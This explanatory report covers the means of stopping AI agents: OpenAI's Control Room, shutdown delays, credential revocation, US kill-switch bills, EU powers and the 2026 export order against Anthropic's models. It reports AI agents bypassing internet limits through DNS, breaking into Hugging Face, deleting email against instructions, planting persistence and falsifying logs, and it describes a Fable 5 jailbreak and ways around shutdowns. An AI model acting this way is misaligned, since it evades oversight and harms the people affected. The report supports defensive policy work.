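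If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject every request until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this safeguard already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, which would otherwise be the obvious way around it.

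Failing closed would be much more disruptive on a customer API, because a fault in the stopping system would cut off every customer at once, including those with harmless agents or no agents. A provider might reasonably let its servers keep using their last valid permissions during a short fault, but then an attacker who could disable the stopping system could also delay a stop.

### How much an agent does before it stops

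A simple formula shows how much each delay matters:

actions before the stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Propagation time is the time between the order to cut off access and the last reply. In an invented example, an agent takes 10 actions a minute, and the provider needs 30 minutes to detect a problem and 10 minutes to decide. The order then takes 35 seconds to spread, which is the worst case in Control Room. The agent keeps going for 40 minutes and 35 seconds and takes about 406 actions. In the same time, 700 agents, roughly the number that Homeland Security News Wire gives for the July attack on Hugging Face, would take about 284,000 actions.

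The table changes one or more of these times and keeps everything else the same.

| Invented case | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Actions by one agent | Actions by 700 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 min | 10 min | 35 s | 406 | 284,000 |
| The order takes effect at once | 30 min | 10 min | 0 s | 400 | 280,000 |
| Detection takes half as long | 15 min | 10 min | 35 s | 256 | 179,000 |
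| Staff take 30 minutes to decide | 30 min | 30 min | 35 s | 606 | 424,000 |
| A monitor detects the problem in a minute and orders the stop itself | 1 min | 0 min | 35 s | 16 | 11,000 |

Detection makes up 74% of the delay in the starting case, and propagation only 1.4%. Eliminating the 35-second propagation delay would prevent about 6 actions per agent, while halving the detection time would prevent 150. Propagation matters more once a company automates the other steps. In the last row it accounts for more than a third of the delay, so OpenAI has good reason to work on it if its monitors are fast. Automation also has drawbacks. eWeek reports OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring needs about 20% more computing power relative to the work it monitors. A monitor that can stop jobs without human approval will also stop some harmless ones.

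Ten actions a minute is a guess. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, that gives a rough sense of scale. Over four weeks, coding agents in BeyondTrust's research asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. The agent in the example would therefore complete about one such request a minute.

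The calculation also assumes that one order stops all 700 agents. In Control Room, one order covers everything running under the same job ID. If 700 customer-run agents used 700 different accounts, the provider would have to find and close each account, and the agents it found last would run the longest.

The number of actions is only a rough guide to harm, since the worst action may come first. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a single message, and stopping the model a minute later would not have taken it back. Fast cut-offs are most useful against harm that builds up over many steps, such as repeated payments or a long break-in.

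### What keeps going after the cut

Besides completed payments and running scripts, an agent may leave behind something that restarts it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to look for such "persistence mechanisms" in advance. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the example of code an agent plants to reopen access later. The agencies are particularly concerned about agents that copy a model's parameters or run a model where nobody is monitoring it, because such agents would no longer need the provider.

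Passwords and access tokens also keep working after the cut-off. If the invoice agent has sent the bank login to another program, that program can still use it after the model API is closed, until the bank changes the login. ExecutiveGov notes that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services, and the workshop report calls for more attention to revoking credentials. Revoking them can take longer than stopping the model, because somebody has to find every credential the agent could reach and contact each service that issued one. Saul advises keeping a list of these credentials before an incident occurs.

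Some stolen credentials are model API keys. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of between several hundred dollars and $1,700 in one night. Lebanon24 adds that only the company that issued a key can revoke it, at the request of an account holder who may not know about the leak. A provider that spots unusual charges could act without waiting for the owner, but it might cut off a customer whose heavy use was legitimate.

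A harness may also hold keys for models from more than one provider. If Anthropic's server returns an error, the harness can send the same record of the task to OpenAI or to an open-weight model on another machine, and the agent can continue from roughly where it stopped. Anthropic's cut-off would then interrupt the agent for only a few seconds, even though it worked as intended.

### A switch on the customer's side

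The agent's owner can prevent such a switch by controlling the connection to every model. A company can send all its agents' requests through a gateway, a server that inspects traffic leaving the company's network. IT Brew quotes Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, who favours gateways because they can flag sudden spikes in requests or unusually large data transfers. If an agent misbehaves, the company can block its access to all models at the gateway.

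In November, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced AI Kill Switch, which it says provides quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for containing agents across Falcon, its security platform. A company that controls its own agents' access has a clear advantage over a provider, since it knows what its agents are supposed to do and can stop one without affecting anyone else's. But a gateway only controls traffic that passes through it. An employee's OpenClaw agent on a home computer would bypass it, and so would a criminal's agent, since a criminal has no reason to install a gateway. Only the provider can cut off those agents, and only while they use its models.

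Few companies seem ready to act quickly. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten were confident of finding and removing rogue agents, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much effect the agents had had. Both figures reflect the leaders' opinions, not test results, and the first looks optimistic next to the second. Homeland Security News Wire recommends shutdown drills, which would test this confidence. It says the drills should include agents working as a team, since testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

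### Telling customers and keeping records

An agent's owner may first learn about a cut-off from an error message. Advance notice gives a criminal time to switch to another model, but without an explanation, honest businesses may spend hours looking for a fault in their own software. For a single account, the best compromise is probably to send a notice at the moment of the cut-off, with the reason and a way to appeal. The case for advance notice is stronger for a planned shutdown of all agents, because thousands of businesses would need to finish or hand over work in progress.

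People harmed by an agent also need to be told, and they may have no account with the provider. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. The TechRadar article objects that the guide addresses the laboratories but gives their victims no instructions. It also criticises the guide for omitting API tokens from the layers companies should monitor, since a deployed agent uses these tokens to act on other systems.

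If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, investigators will need the vendor's record of the agent's steps and the affected company's logs of what reached its systems. For the invoice agent, the provider would have the model's replies, the owner's machine would have the harness's log, and the bank would have the payment records. Running the agent again may not fill a gap in the records, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The federal guide therefore calls for preserving the model's parameters and working environment as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA. Lebanon24 adds that the guide calls for logs an agent can't alter, including a record of actions the agent attempted but the system refused.

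The records also matter for the repair. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) notes that the guide tells organisations to find the root cause of an incident as well as fix the weakness the agent exploited. A provider that closes an account and deletes its history would stop the agent but might not learn why it went wrong.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

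OpenAI stopped many of its own agents in September 2026. The Insider reports that a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The model contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses. DNS can carry messages because a computer can put text into the name it looks up. Another model, which was monitoring the one in training, detected the contact.

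The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face attack.

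Earlier that summer, OpenAI had also paused internal access to a single model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed, as it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company developed new tests, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

These cases show that a developer can stop its own agents and change their working conditions before restarting them. Stopping customers' agents would be harder, because the provider would lose revenue and the customers would have to accept the changes or switch providers. Restarting them safely would also be harder. The Vanguard USA reports that the federal guide tells operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent. OpenAI can check all of these for its research. For an OpenClaw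 agent, most of them are on the owner's machine, so Anthropic could test its own model and its own off-switch but would have to rely on what the owner reports about the rest.

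## Who could order a shutdown, and under what law

A provider can cut off its own customers without a government order. Its contract with them typically lets it suspend an account that breaks its usage rules or threatens its security, and the provider judges whether that has happened. A customer who disagrees can appeal to the company or sue for breach of contract, but the agent stays cut off in the meantime. Providers can also change the terms for everyone, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when its flat-rate subscriptions stopped covering third-party agent tools.

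A government's power to order a shutdown matters when a provider can't see a problem or has commercial reasons to leave a model running. The US had no law written for this purpose when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained in an opinion article that Washington had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

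### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026 to create a procedure for such emergencies. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. Under a separate emergency power, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The company would carry out the order itself because, according to Anadolu Agency, the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers.

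The bill covers a model only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A model that took $150 million of computing power at today's prices could therefore fall outside the law if prices halved, because the same computing power would then cost $75 million. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

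The company must also operate the model or a system that incorporates it, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These conditions could cover both the model's developer and a company that sells a popular agent built on somebody else's model.

The revenue test may leave out new models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says the test counts revenue from the model itself. On that reading, a model that launched in March and earned $3 billion by December would be exempt until January, because it had earned nothing the year before. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new when the Commerce Department acted against them, so the bill might not have covered them. The wording could also mean revenue from all of a company's covered models, in which case the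 test would include most of the new models it would otherwise miss.

The bill would require CISA to write rules within 90 days of enactment. Under those rules, each covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the model down, and suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that poses a risk. The bill doesn't mention agents, but running an agent is arguably a use pattern, so this provision comes closest to a power to shut down agentic API access.

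When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider a graduated response, in which the provider could slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Slowing the model would only delay the invoice agent, and an earlier version might let it carry on much as before. The Secretary would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure as well. The Secretary would only have to consider these things, so the final rules could leave some of them out.

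An emergency order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but would not need their agreement. Any of the following counts if it happens outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
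- The model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples in the bill include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own parameters.

The $100 million damage threshold is high for a single agent. An invoice agent that kept paying the plumber's $480 would have to make more than 208,000 duplicate payments to reach it. A fault in a widely used model could reach it much sooner. If agents at 50,000 companies each made five such payments, the total would be $120 million. The criterion for an unintended goal requires no damage, so the Secretary could perhaps act on an agent like the one that deleted Summer Yue's email against her instructions, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

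A company under an order would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through audits, operating data or on-site inspections, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The order would bind only that company, so an incident at OpenAI would not let the Secretary close Anthropic's API. The general recall of agents that Gary Marcus proposed would need a covered incident at every provider.

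The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill gives customers no right to petition, even if their businesses depend on the model.

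The bill does not specify when an order expires or what a company must show to have it lifted. If engineers fixed the fault after three weeks, the deadline for reconsideration would have passed. The company would then have to persuade the Secretary to withdraw the order or challenge it in court.

Fines would run up to $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, $20 million is nearly 15 times the model's average daily revenue. For a company that earns $20 billion, it is just over a third of daily revenue, so paying the fine might cost less than shutting down. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order, which a company would find much harder to treat as a business expense.

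### Agents the bill would miss

The thresholds and the exclusion for testing leave several kinds of agent outside the bill or in doubt.

| Agent | Would an order reach it? |
|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent that uses a leading commercial model through its API | Yes, if the model and the provider meet the thresholds |
| The same agent running on an open-weight model on its owner's machine | No, because the owner runs the model and no provider can refuse its requests |
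| An agent that uses a commercial model developed with $60 million of computing power | No |
| An internal agent that uses an unreleased model in a test | Probably not |
| A criminal's agent that does exactly what the criminal told it to do | Unclear |

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the probable gap for internal agents might leave out that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers, and the bill doesn't settle the point. Some exclusion for testing makes sense, since researchers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and might test less if each failure could bring a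 federal order. But the exclusion could end when an agent reaches somebody else's computers.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reports Lieu's view that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem", because people can download them and change them however they like. The bill does not explicitly exempt them, so it might still cover a large company that rented out an open-weight model through its own API. An order could close that API but would not stop downloaded copies from running.

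It is unclear whether the bill covers the criminal's agent, because it refers to conduct or goals that the "developer or operator" did not intend. If it is enough that the developer did not intend the theft, an order could reach the agent. If the bill requires that neither of them intended it, the agent falls outside, because the operator did. The provider could still close the account under its own terms, probably faster than an order could take effect.

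### The emergency button and other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in September, the AI Emergency Button Act. By his description, anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the company, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. The bill would therefore help when a company wants to stop its model and lacks the means, but not when it refuses.

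On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. The objection blocked unanimous consent without defeating the bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed Associated Press interviews in which members of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance.

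Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus eight days earlier, and he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Neither bill had become law as December began. A bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

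Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN. The Secretary could act before an incident, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires one to have already occurred. But halting development might not shut down API access to a model already on sale. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

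Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill that Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. As of September, they had not published the text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

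Such overrides may determine whether states could create their own shutdown powers. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, though a company would surely argue that a shutdown order amounts to such an obligation. Lieu is willing to let federal law displace state rules but opposes a federal standard that states may not exceed.

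### The European Union's power over models

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The article applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and so covers the models behind most agents. The US Congress is still debating such a power.

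The Commission can make the request where it is "necessary and appropriate", without showing that anybody has died or lost money. It can also ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. A request to reduce a risk might cover only a model's agent features and leave chat available. Article 92 allows the Commission to ask for access to the model through its API to carry out the evaluation.

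Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider and can make binding any commitments the provider offers. This process is better suited to fixing a lasting defect in a model than to stopping an attack in progress. Article 93 sets no emergency timetable like the 48 hours and five days in the American bill.

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which equals the maximum fine for defying an American emergency order for 30 days. The Commission must hear the provider before it imposes the fine, and the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

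The Commission could have a model withdrawn only from the European market, so an invoice agent in Lyon would stop but one in Ohio could carry on, unless the provider withdrew the model everywhere. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may miss some of the same internal agents as the American bill. It does apply to open-weight models, but a company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

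### Why cutting the power is a poor fallback

If a provider defied an access order, officials might consider cutting the electricity to its data centres. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. Officials would first have to find the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so there are more possible sites, and they are smaller and harder to spot. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. It is also uncertain which official has legal authority to order the cut.

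Colgan and colleagues place a power cut at the end of a series of six responses.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
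| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies and data-centre operators | Officials must reach many companies, and missing one leaves a route open |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

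Closing a model API falls under the second and third responses, which are cheaper and more precise than the later ones. The provider knows where its servers are and can refuse requests without a utility's help. But an access order depends on the provider's cooperation, and the fallbacks are weak. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms won't act. A judge would need evidence, which might take weeks to find if the agent had falsified its logs, as in one of their scenarios.

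In that scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and starts extracting payments. The developer has no operational control over this copy, so ordering the developer to close its API wouldn't stop the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover the firm only if it had earned $500 million from the technology, which a mid-sized firm almost certainly hasn't. CISA might use its rules to make developers keep a means of disabling licensed copies, but the bill doesn't clearly require this.

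Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this. It would require companies to maintain the means of shutdown, but its audit provision applies after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order. Unless CISA added drills to its rules, a company's shutdown could be fully tested for the first time in a real emergency.

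### Objections to a government power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that it is "very unlikely" federal officials could use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He seems right about fast attacks. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials. If 700 agents each took ten actions a minute, they could take another 420,000 actions in every hour of delay. The bill would be more useful against a company that knows about a continuing problem and won't stop it.

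Thierer worries more about misuse of the power. He thinks officials are "far more likely" to use it wrongly or create new problems than to stop an emergency. This objection has some force because the triggers are broad, and a hostile Secretary could describe almost any unwelcome behaviour by a model as an unintended goal. Thierer himself describes the system in the Hugging Face breach as doing what it was told and finding vulnerabilities on the way, which shows how easily people could disagree over what counts as an unintended goal. The Secretary would have to justify the order to Congress and could lose in court, but the company would lose revenue in the meantime.

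The bill also raises a question of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because a company would get a hearing before a fine but not before a shutdown order. Emergency powers often work this way, since the harm could continue while a hearing took place. The case for acting first is much weaker once the danger has passed. A fixed expiry date, with a hearing before any renewal, would address most of the due process concern without slowing the initial order.

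Thierer also sees a threat to free speech. He calls a mandated kill switch over any information or communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which its backers abandoned partly because central control could threaten speech. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary act against one company after an incident, not against the whole internet. Still, shutting down a popular model would take a writing and research tool away from millions of people who had done nothing wrong. An order that suspended agents but left chat running would harm speech less, provided the company could distinguish agent use from chat.

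Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. He warns that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage, since American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. As a precedent he cites the drone industry, where the US demanded years of approvals while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

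Lieu replies that the bill would not slow companies down in building their models, and compares it to car crash testing. Neither that comparison nor the one to drone approvals fits well, because both checks come before a product goes on sale, whereas the bill would require no approval before release. Large providers can already close their own APIs, so keeping that ability should be a small burden. A mistaken or overly long order would be a greater one, and the bill's appeal rules give companies only limited protection against it.

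## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, although the department's order barred only foreign nationals from using them. The department relied on export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country.

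### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. A person close to the company, quoted by Reuters in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

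Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

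Accounts of the next day differ. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a White House official who told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The 90 minutes therefore seem to have been a deadline for withdrawing or fixing the model before any order existed, and the order took effect immediately when it came.

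Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

### How an order against some users reached all of them

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it, which is called a deemed export. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence if a Canadian bookkeeper in Ohio used Fable 5 to run the invoice agent, and it would have needed one for its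 own foreign engineers.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Checking passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem, because many employees may share one company's API account. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, a complete shutdown was the cautious choice.

An order against agents could easily have the same result, since a provider facing heavy penalties for every agent it missed would have a strong reason to close the API to everyone.

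### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

According to the Reuters report, Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. Officials also objected to the company's conduct. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" in its response, and David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak. The source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused.

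Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had not unlocked any special capabilities. It said the technique essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company also argued that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases.

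More than 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort. The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They asked the government to lift the order and handle such risks openly in future.

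Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the letter also criticized the order for taking "the best models" away from defenders. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models were not unique, as is Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's narrower claim, that this particular jailbreak did not unlock those abilities, is easier to defend. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's tests contradict this, and the government has not publicly disclosed evidence that would settle the question.

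The order may have had other causes besides the jailbreak. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials had been alarmed to learn that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved for Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China.

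Sacks denied any link between the order and the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Relations later improved, and Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported in September that personality differences had worsened the clash. This doesn't prove that the order was a reprisal, but outsiders could not rule it out because officials acted through a private letter and gave little public evidence.

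### Applying export law to a rented model

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world. It invoked a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. It also relied on rules against military-intelligence use, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says are tied to specific countries.

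A Fable 5 customer in Shanghai would have sent text to Anthropic and received text back without receiving a copy of the model, whereas a chip shipped to Shanghai leaves the country. Lawfare notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, but the Senate had not yet acted on it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mayer Brown points out that the bill suggests lawmakers thought the department needed extra authority, whereas the letter appears to rest on the assumption that the department already had it.

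In support of the government's reading, Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capability should stop it first and examine the technical merits later. The first point is correct, but it doesn't establish that using a model remotely is an export.

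A better argument for the government is that the model's output is controlled technology. Export rules define technology broadly enough that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, and the user certainly receives those. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, however, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled output. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it could survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published code as protected speech.

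In a letter to the Commerce Department on frontier model export controls (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties, including Lieu, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence behind the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

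The one publicly documented customer lawsuit did not settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, dropped its suit after access returned, according to a page by its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Despite the order's doubtful legal basis, Anthropic obeyed within hours, while saying publicly that the order was wrong. Companies are also under some pressure to follow the administration's voluntary review process, because Kessler said they now know that his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't.

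### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first, for a short list of users. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations named in an annex to a new letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The exemption shows that an order can be more precise when a model has few users and the provider knows who they are, but Fable 5 had far too many users for the same approach.

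On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, he said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW reported that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed.

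| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General release | Selected Glasswing partners | Available |
| Evening of 12 June to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Available |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for all customers | Approved for listed organisations | Available |
| From 1 July | General release, with a stricter classifier | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others | Available |

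In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick announced that neither model needed an export licence any longer. But Anthropic said on the same day that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The remaining limits on Mythos 5 therefore seem to have rested on an understanding between the company and the government rather than on a licence requirement.

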